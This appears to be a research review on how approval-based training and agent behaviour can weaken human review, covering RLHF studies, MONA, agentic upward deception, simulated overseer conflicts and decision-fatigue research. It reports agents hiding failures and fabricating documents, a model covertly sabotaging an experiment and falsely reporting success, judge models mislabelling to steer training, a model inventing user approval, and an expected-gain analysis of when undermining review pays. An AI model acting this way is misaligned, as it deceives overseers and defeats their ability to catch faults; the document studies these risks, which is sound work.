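| Questions, task-specific proxy | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general proxy | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. Evaluators caught about 35% of wrong answers in the first run, down from 59%, and 52% of faulty programs, down from about 70%. The last column is easier to interpret than the error rate because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as disagreement with the model. An undecided evaluator therefore added to the errors when the answer was right, but counted as having withheld approval when it was wrong.

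Fatigue or laziness does not explain the rise in evaluators' errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both models. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three runs, though the last figure represents only nine people.

Errors in the model's outputs became harder to see after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for wrong answers. In one case it began by arguing for answer A and ended by arguing for B. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and used invented or selective evidence that evaluators found convincing. Its faulty programs also often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the one from after passed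 only 26.8%, but evaluators noticed that the earlier program was faulty because it failed the first test they tried.

The faulty programs had also become less readable. They had more complex branching and fewer helper functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one part of a job. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on tests, which these programs tended to pass. Evaluators also found fewer of the lines they usually looked for first, such as code that might read past the end of a list.

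But the reward in the programming run depended on two automatic tests, which gave the same score to clear and tangled code. Human approval therefore could not have led training to favour tangled code. The run shows that code can become less readable when the reward does not favour readability.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Correctness rose, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often than after training on the proxies. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

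### How approval can rise without better answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets half of them right. Reviewers approve an assumed 80% of the right answers. They approve 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, the same rates as in the run with the task-specific proxy.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
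| Wrong answers approved | 41 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Overall approval | 60.5% | 72.5% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 34% | 45% |

A company that tracked only approval would see a 12-point improvement, even though the model answers no more questions correctly than before and its approved answers are less trustworthy.

The same arithmetic shows why training might take this route. If q is the share of answers that are right, a the approval rate for right answers and b the approval rate for wrong ones, then

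approval = q × a + (1 − q) × b

To reach 72.5% approval without making wrong answers more convincing, the model would have to raise q from 50% to about 81%. A reward based on approval would be the same either way. Making wrong answers more convincing also reduces the reward for being right. Each additional percentage point of correctness adds a − b to approval, which falls from 0.39 points at the start to 0.15 once reviewers approve 65% of wrong answers.

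Approval actually rose by 6.0 points, half the rise in the example. Evaluators probably also approved fewer correct answers after training, which would help explain why their overall error rate rose so much.

### Whether ordinary training has this effect

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the experiment represents ordinary RLHF. They examined its code and found that the proxy scored each argument without access to the story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The code also cut each story to a few hundred tokens before the language model read it. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the proxy could not recognise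 it, the model could do little to raise its score except sound more convincing.

They then repeated the run with the general proxy. With roughly the original setup, the proxy's score rose while accuracy fell somewhat, as before. They next switched to Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the model and the proxy, and had the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose to more than 70%.

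Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but the older model or its prompts must also have contributed. When they cut the text again while keeping the newer model and prompts, the model learned little, yet its accuracy did not fall as its score rose.

Their critique does not overturn the human results. The evaluators had the full passage, and they mistook the trained model's wrong answers for correct ones more often. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, and they did not repeat the programming run or the run with the task-specific proxy, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programming, they found that the code truncated about 35% of the prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens. A tight limit may favour dense code, so some of the lost readability may have nothing to do with reviewers.

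According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design, because human evaluators often cannot see everything either. This is true of many hurried approvals. Still, the experiment is better evidence about the effects of training when raters cannot check the work than about how large those effects are in a typical product. Chandna and colleagues consider the reported effects "likely significantly inflated", but they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

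*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that higher ratings can come with more misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest rating, which the study describes as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading people with true statements. For example, an otherwise accurate summary of changes might omit the removal of a security check. But the study measured the language of the responses, so it doesn't show how many more faults a reviewer would miss because of the increase in paltering.

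### Training on tired approvals

The approvals used in training may come from tired users, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which this makes later review worse. A tired user approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads smoothly. The company treats the approval as a sign of success and trains on it. The next model produces more confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, so its users scrutinise the work less, and their approvals enter the next round of training.

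This view is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and report no experiment in which it ran from beginning to end. There is some evidence for individual steps. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Some companies train on users' reactions, and training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

The least supported step in the argument is that the new model's output makes reviewers less careful. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained but tried just as hard. These evaluators worked under time limits and earned bonuses for correct verdicts, so ordinary users might behave differently.

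Another difficulty is that a model learns very little from approval when users approve almost everything. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 prompts. If they had approved 99% of harmless commands throughout, a reward based on approval would have favoured harmless commands by 16 percentage points early on and only 4 later. In this example, fatigue weakens the reward's preference for harmless commands but doesn't create a preference for anything else. Training on approval would push a model towards confident summaries only if tired users still preferred some outputs to others, and fluency was one of the things they preferred.

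Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for this with a "style-fatigue" analysis, which would track whether an agent's output becomes more confident, easier to skim or longer as its user shows more signs of fatigue. A correlation could have other causes, since long sessions also contain different tasks from short ones.

One objection is that preference training can correct itself, because users can give low ratings to output that hinders review. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users like fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical. They would accept training on approvals only if developers also audited those approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. One such measure could be how many planted errors reviewers catch.

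### What a reviewer cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the gap between approval and correctness for reviewers who see only part of what an agent did. Each course of action has a true value and an estimated value, which is what the reviewer would conclude from the visible part. Standard RLHF learns the estimate. Averaged over an agent's behaviour,

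estimated value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If no behaviour has both the highest estimated value and the highest true value, the one estimated to be best has a higher estimated value but a lower true value than the one that is truly best. It must therefore involve more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", and they call a reduction in underestimation that lowers true value "overjustification". Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

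In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. A successful installation looks the same with or without the instruction, but a failed one with errors suppressed leaves the log blank, so the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. As an invented illustration, suppose that not trying is worth 0, an openly reported failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, because hidden failures take longer to repair. A reviewer who believes that 10% of blank logs conceal a failure will value a blank log at −0.6. The agent then gets a rating 4.4 higher for hiding a failure than for reporting it, although hiding is worse for the user. Reporting gets the higher rating only if the reviewer believes that more than five in six blank logs conceal a failure.

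A distrustful reviewer can cause the opposite problem. In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the reviewer suspects that a missing message means the agent skipped it. The agent then does better by printing a long log that proves it did the work, even though the reviewer would prefer not to read it. The theory predicts that the agent will either hide evidence or add to the reviewer's workload, depending on what the reviewer assumes when there is no message.

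Lang and colleagues checked both examples in small simulations, and the learned behaviour matched the theory almost everywhere. They also tried a version of RLHF that accounts for what the reviewer cannot see, and it learned the best behaviour in three of the four cases where standard RLHF failed. To use this version in practice, a developer would need to know what each reviewer believes, and even perfect knowledge of those beliefs is sometimes not enough to determine the right reward.

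### Systems that change the people who judge them

This model assumes that the reviewer never tires or changes. Research on recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, drops that assumption. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score either by predicting its users better or by changing who they are and what they like until they are easier to predict.

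Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and they show that a change in the training method can reveal it. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers centred on zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other less variable in the next round, which reduced later errors. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. When the researchers added a procedure that trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, the learners often did exploit it, even though the measure of success had not changed.

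They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between environments so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. It worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove their preferences towards a single point, and one trained only for immediate engagement did so less strongly. Carroll and colleagues suggest penalising shifts that differ greatly from how preferences would develop under random recommendations. The penalty reduced manipulation in the simulation, but it could also penalise harmless influence.

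A reviewer's standards could shift in a similar way. If people who have seen a hundred brief summaries come to expect nothing longer, they become easier to satisfy, and a system trained over a long period could gain from that. Neither study involved reviewers, and both used simulated users. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders have on users' preferences.

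### Removing the reward for multi-step influence

Suppose an agent asks a developer to approve forty trivial requests and then a dangerous one, which the developer, now worn out, approves. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. If the trivial requests made the last approval more likely, training reinforces them too, whether or not anyone understands why they helped.

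Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

while a MONA agent learns to maximise

reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful this action will be

The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, because the overseer rewards steps that seem likely to help later. But the agent gets no reward for consequences the overseer did not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective an agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. In the example, the reward for each trivial request would depend only on what the overseer thought of it at the time, and needless requests would presumably get little reward.

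The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, in a task where the agent helps set the standard for its own work. The agent first wrote tests for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored high even though its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced lower scores but better programs.

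In another task, the agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality indirectly in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it, so the monitor's penalty was not what drove it to use tone.

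The overseer has to make the forecast without seeing the results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a fixed copy of the model got when it finished the task, the agent learned to pass nationality to that copy, and the problem returned.

MONA does not help when a single action is enough to mislead. An agent can win approval in one step by bundling forty files under one confident summary, as can a chatbot by flattering its user. Farquhar and colleagues hope that other methods can deal with such cases, which are often easier to detect. MONA agents also cannot learn good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring closer monitoring.

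### Timing, number of requests and isolation

In the experiments, RLHF led to more persuasive answers and less readable programs. The experiments do not show whether training also changes when a model asks for a decision, how often it asks, or whether the reviewer consults anyone else. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published some evidence on the first two.

Cursor Tab suggests edits while a developer types. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they trained it on the suggestions that users accepted and rejected. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

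0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer to reject. Training had reduced the number of decisions they had to make.

Training pushed Cursor's coding agent, Composer, in the other direction. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Nothing in the reward discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed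 the trend and changed the reward.

Composer is direct evidence that training on users' reactions can change when an agent makes requests and how many it makes. The two products suggest that the direction of the change depends on details of the reward, such as how much an agent receives for doing nothing. Neither account includes a measurement of whether users caught more or fewer faults. Some of Composer's questions may have been useful, since a risky edit is often a good reason to ask.

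Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so attempts to exploit the reward are noticed and help the company fix it. That is plausible when an agent starts making fewer edits, because the drop shows up on a chart. It is less plausible for defects that nobody notices, because one of Cursor's measures of success is how often an agent's edits remain in the codebase, and edits with unnoticed defects remain there too.

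None of these studies measured whether training isolates reviewers from their colleagues. Training could in principle favour answers that leave a developer feeling no need to ask a colleague, since the colleague might find a fault the developer missed. Testing this would require comparing how often reviewers seek a second opinion on a model's work before and after its training.

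## The view that a capable AI may weaken review on purpose

An agent might submit forty files under one confident summary because the developer will then miss the fault. In that case the weak review is what the agent's choice was for, and tired reviewers or habits from training don't fully explain it. The argument that capable systems may do this has four premises:

1. The system has an aim that review could block.
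2. It can predict what the reviewer will miss.
3. It controls some of the oversight conditions.
4. It expects to gain more by weakening review than by leaving it alone.

Here, a system has an aim if its choices promote an outcome in varied circumstances and it switches methods when one fails. A chess program aims to win in this sense, which doesn't require it to be conscious. The aim need not be sinister or even the system's own. For example, if an agent is told to finish the login code tonight, a careful reviewer could stop it from achieving that aim.

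### Control and expected gain

The easiest premise to accept is that an AI has some control over how humans review its work. A coding agent largely decides how big a change to submit and what to mention in the summary, although the product may determine when approval prompts appear. But a careless agent has just as much control as a scheming one, so control alone doesn't show that an agent is weakening review on purpose.

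Whether weakening review pays depends partly on how good the review was. Let c be the catch rate for the action in question and c′ the catch rate after the agent has interfered. Let V be the value of the action to the agent's aim, s the chance that somebody notices the interference, and K the cost to the aim if they do. Interference pays when

(c − c′) × V > s × K

If an action is worth V to an agent, the fall from about 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study of approval prompts would be worth 0.12V. If exposure would lose the agent 10V, interference would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below 1.2%. For a hypothetical reviewer who catches 90% of such actions, halving that rate would be worth 0.45V, and interference would be worthwhile up to a 4.5% chance of exposure. An agent therefore has more reason to interfere with good review than with poor review, which already lets most actions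 through.

The agent could also ask openly for permission, which would do little to hinder most work because users approve nearly everything. The premise that the agent gains by weakening review is therefore most plausible when someone has already refused permission or surely would.

### Predicting the reviewer

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports how often the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. Early in reinforcement learning, it did so in most of the long coding tasks. In training on alignment and harmlessness, the rate was about 5% at the end. So models sometimes take into account that something will check their work. But a grader can be a simple program, and predicting what it will accept is a different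 task from predicting what a human reviewer will miss.

In a simulated scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it had to run. It reasoned in writing that cancelling the job would alert the project lead and that the team would probably restart it, so it looked for something subtler. Its prediction of how its fictional overseers would react affected what it did next.

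Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected, and it treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. None of these results shows that a model can predict which faults a particular tired developer will miss. It may not need to, since a general expectation that people skim long changes would often be accurate enough.

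### Agents that hide their own failures

The premise about aims is the hardest to establish. Agents often mislead their users about failed work, which might suggest that they aim to escape scrutiny. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 agents 200 tasks with ordinary problems, such as a broken tool or a document that did not exist. The instructions did not encourage lying, and an honest agent would have reported the problem.

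| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file would not open | Answered without reporting this | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the needed information | Answered without reporting this | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file would not open, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file and did not say so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There was no download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
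| The document to download did not exist | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the two download tasks, agents also wrote the missing document themselves in 22% and 45% of cases and passed it off as the real one. The records show that agents often had evidence of the failure. One agent noted that it had found no dose for a drug, then gave a specific dose anyway.

Guo and colleagues call this "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their managers. By their definition, an agent deceives when its final report on a task indicates success but the full record of its actions indicates failure. The definition does not refer to intention, and they say that the behaviour can arise without any objective to deceive. They suggest that training favours answers that look complete, and that agents treat a brief error message as a minor glitch.

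Follow-up experiments on three of the agents support this explanation. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to say that the file would not open. Without that requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one agent, from 95% to 72.5% for another and from 87.5% to 52.5% for the third. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also lowered the rates, from 64–83% to 25–50%. An agent trying to hide its failures would have no obvious reason to hide fewer of them when the format changed.

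Hiding a failure also differs from managing a reviewer's attention. These agents gave a false account of the work, and a user who received a corrected account would have learned of the failure at once. The study used another AI model, GPT-5, to judge the final answers, and had no human reviewer whose workload or alertness could vary. The agents might have written the same reports regardless of how skilled or tired the reader was.

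The rates come from tasks that an agent could not complete honestly, so they are far higher than in mixed work. Anthropic screened training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In training environments shared by both models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the screening to flag only clear-cut contradictions, so it will have missed subtler ones.

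### Simulated conflicts with overseers

The Gemini scenario fits the argument better because the model had something to protect. Lynch and colleagues set it in a fictional research project that was removing a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini found messages showing that it had already objected twice and that the project lead had restricted its posting rights. It secretly made the procedure ineffective and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the lead asked specific questions about the run.

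Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 did so covertly in one of 20. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined. With only 20 runs per model, these rates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's covert rate is about 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert cases in 20 runs could have a true rate as high as 16%.

Open interference was much more common. Each of the other 11 models blocked or changed the experiment and told the team in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. This still overrides the people in charge, but they can respond to it. A model whose aim conflicts with an overseer's decision therefore does not necessarily hide what it does.

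A second experiment tested whether models distort information that affects later decisions. AI companies use models as judges to label other models' behaviour, and may use the labels in training. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied what they told the judge about how the label would be used.

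| Judge | Correct label would discourage refusals | Wrong label would discourage compliance's opposite: refusals strengthened | No stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% wrong | 16.7% wrong | 27.8% wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% wrong | 3.3% wrong | – |

In the first column of results, the researchers told the judge that "non-compliant" transcripts would serve as negative examples, which would train the refusals away. In the second, "compliant" transcripts would serve as the negative examples, so correct labels would no longer have that effect. The judges labeled the same transcripts differently depending on the stated consequence, which is better evidence that they had an aim than anything they wrote about their reasons. Some judges also gave wrong labels when they could have declined to answer, at rates from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Claude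 Sonnet 4.6.

Judge models from other companies gave the wrong label in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls where the correct label would train refusals away. But the researchers chose transcripts about subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the comparison does not show that other companies' models are more reliable in general.

In a third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to influence an employee's decision over time. Its fictional employer had published a misleading safety result, and managers had told it to drop the matter. The model gave the hesitant employee evidence, reminded her of the stakes, warned that some of the evidence might soon disappear, and helped her word a question to outside researchers. It also told her repeatedly that she did not have to act. Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this pattern because each message is reasonable on its own and they had no reliable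 way to score the pattern automatically. Another AI model played the employee, so the scenario does not show how a real person would respond.

All these scenarios are contrived. The researchers searched for failures and revised the scenarios against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Imitation may also explain the behaviour. Gemini was given a history in which it had already protested and lost, and it may have continued the story as a writer would. If so, the behaviour would be less likely to appear in ordinary coding, though no less harmful where it did.

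Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Gemini voiced this suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. In earlier work that Lynch and colleagues cite, suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness raised its rate of blackmail in a simulation from 0% to about 7%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that such awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better or worse than it is.

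### Ordinary use

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing agents pursue goals of their own in practice. The dangerous actions in its incident log came from overeagerness. For example, one agent deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction.

Anthropic later found a similar pattern when it monitored internal traffic, which included real work and evaluations. It found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model invented a quotation from the user. In another, it posed as the user when instructing a second agent, and an automated check blocked the command. These cases are serious for oversight because the model invented a decision that belonged to a person. But the model was trying to complete the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception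 or evasion of oversight.

Anthropic's simulated audit of about 4,100 sessions also suggests overeagerness. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass a required approval, but slightly less inclined to test the limits of its permissions without a reason. A system seeking control for its own sake would probably do more of both. Anthropic calls this weak evidence. The audit also found fewer false claims of finished work than in previous models.

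More serious incidents came to light in the summer. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models attacked real outside systems after a configuration error connected them to the internet. In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. That count doesn't show why the model exceeded its task.

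These reports did not overturn the March statement, but they made Anthropic less sure how small the danger was. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, citing uncertainty after the incidents. The report still called it "very unlikely" that testing had missed severe and pervasive misalignment. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating of low.

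Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to Claude's aims. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that look for broken rules have little to flag when an agent sends an honest request at a bad moment, so low rates of rule-breaking are weak evidence of how often agents influence oversight conditions.

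At least one agent has acted against a reviewer outside a test. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent known as MJ Rathbun that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make him reverse the decision. If they are right, the agent put pressure on a reviewer who had blocked its aim. But it did so publicly and after the decision, so it was not exploiting inattention. The model could also have been imitating angry posts about rejected code, which are common online.

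### When to call the behaviour deliberate

For this argument, an agent weakens review deliberately if its behaviour varies with the reviewer's state and that variation serves a consistent aim. Both conditions are necessary. A considerate agent also responds to the reviewer's state, for example by holding its questions until a meeting is over. It would do this for harmless and risky proposed changes alike, whereas a strategic agent would time its requests mainly for changes the reviewer might refuse.

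The two would also differ if the tactic stopped working. If the developer grew suspicious of large bundles and had a colleague check each one, an agent that bundles out of habit would carry on, while one that bundles to get faults past the developer would switch to something else. If the developer no longer objected, the strategic agent would have no reason to keep interfering.

Training can produce behaviour that looks selective even if the agent has no plan concerning its users. Cursor's coding agent, for example, learned to ask questions when an edit was risky, because training rewarded it for doing so. Such a habit should be strongest in situations like those in training. If an agent finds new ways to reach the same result in unfamiliar situations, a strategy becomes the better explanation.

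The judge experiment comes close to meeting the condition about aims, since the judges' labels changed when the consequence did. But it did not vary any reviewer's state, and the judges gave false labels rather than changing how somebody checked their work. Gemini objected openly, then interfered secretly, then confessed as its circumstances changed, but nobody varied how closely the project lead was watching. Mythos 5 did respond to being observed, since it was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer, but its answers were too inconsistent to reveal a stable aim. None of these studies made a reviewer more tired, busier or less attentive and then measured whether the agent changed what it asked for or when it asked.

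## Whether the timing of a request and the isolation of a reviewer matter

An agent can weaken review through timing or isolation, deliberately or not, only if these conditions affect how many faults the reviewer catches. There is little doubt that workload does. People miss more when other tasks compete for their attention, and they approve more dangerous commands after many prompts. Researchers agree less about timing and isolation, partly because each word covers several situations. A request can interrupt another task, arrive just before a deadline, or come late in the day. An isolated reviewer may have no colleague to ask, have only the information the AI supplies, or have come to depend on the AI's reassurance.

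### Requests that interrupt another task

Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, tested whether people handle security warnings worse when interrupted during another task. In a laboratory experiment, 24 people learned which permissions requested by browser extensions were malicious, and had to pass a quiz on them. In two of the three conditions, they then had five seconds to memorise a seven-digit code, and a permission warning appeared either while they were still holding the code in mind or after they had picked it out of a list. In the third condition, there was no code. They had about seven seconds to accept or reject each request.

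Participants responded incorrectly to 22.9% of the warnings that interrupted the memory task, 8.8% of those that came just after it, and 7.4% of those they saw with no other task. The last two rates did not differ significantly, and a delay of a few seconds removed nearly all of the extra errors. The same people took part in all three conditions, in random order, so differences between people cannot explain the result. Brain scans showed less activity in a region involved in recalling facts when a warning interrupted the memory task. Participants with a larger drop in activity also had a larger rise in errors.

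The researchers then ran an online experiment with 856 people who thought they were helping to build a video archive. At one of nine moments, chosen at random for each person, the Chrome browser showed a message offering to remove unwanted software.

| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While a page was loading | 22% |
| While the site was processing a video | 24% |
| After a video ended | 44% |
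| When the first page opened | 45% |
| On moving to another website | 46% |
| On the way to closing the window | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During a video | 79% |
| While copying a payment code | 87% |

Each of the four interrupting moments was significantly worse than each of the five others, after adjusting for how long the message stayed on the screen. But Jenkins and colleagues counted any click as a response, including a click on "dismiss". The table therefore shows how often people engaged with the message, but little about how well they judged it.

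Most coding agents wait until the developer answers an approval prompt, so the developer cannot ignore it the way these people ignored the browser message. The laboratory experiment is the closer comparison because participants had to choose. The effect on developers may be smaller, since they can finish a thought before answering and participants had only seconds, or larger, since a half-written function is more to hold in mind than seven digits. The error rates also include harmless requests that participants wrongly rejected, so they don't directly measure how often participants caught harmful ones.

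The best moments in the online experiment were when people were only waiting. A developer watching an agent work is in that position until they start on something else. Agents usually ask when they need an answer, which may be just after the developer has become absorbed in another task. An agent that saved its non-urgent questions for a pause would probably get better answers. One that asked when the developer was busiest would get worse answers, even if it asked no more questions than before.

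### Requests close to a deadline

People generally make more mistakes when they have to decide faster. In the laboratory experiment, however, people had about seven seconds on average to respond, whether or not a warning interrupted them, so comparing the conditions does not show how much a deadline adds to the effect of an interruption.

A deadline can also lower the catch rate when the reviewer has enough time to read. Refusing a change an hour before a release may delay the release, whereas refusing it a week earlier costs little. The signal detection formula for the reviewer's best criterion can include this cost. If r is the cost of a needless refusal divided by the cost of a missed fault, then

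criterion = d′/2 + ln(r × (1 − p)/p) / d′

Suppose that one item in ten is faulty, that d′ is 2, and that the reviewer considers a missed fault nine times as bad as a needless refusal. The reviewer should then catch 84% of the faults. If a deadline makes a needless refusal three times as bad as before, an equally alert and skilled reviewer should catch only 67%, which doubles the share of missed faults from 16% to 33%.

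This calculation uses invented numbers, and the real effect depends on how much a delay matters to the reviewer. The same shift can happen without a deadline when an agent asks about a design only after building on it.

### Time of day and decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions tires people and leads them to prefer easier options. The best-known evidence is in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on two Israeli parole boards. The judges stopped twice a day to eat, which divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, and returned to about 65% after a break.

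Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fell back on the status quo, which was to refuse. Refusals seemed to take less effort. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. For a developer, though, the easy response to an approval prompt is usually to approve. If the explanation were right and also applied to developers reviewing agents' requests, a dangerous request would be least likely to be refused at the end of a long run of decisions.

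The explanation requires that cases late in a session resemble those at the start. Critics with their own data on the hearings found that prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. If the boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers last, approvals would fall during a session even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues had adjusted for the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and several other factors, but not for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Still, these rates alone could not explain the whole pattern. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, the share of favourable rulings would fall from 35% to 15%, whereas the observed share fell from 65% to nearly zero.

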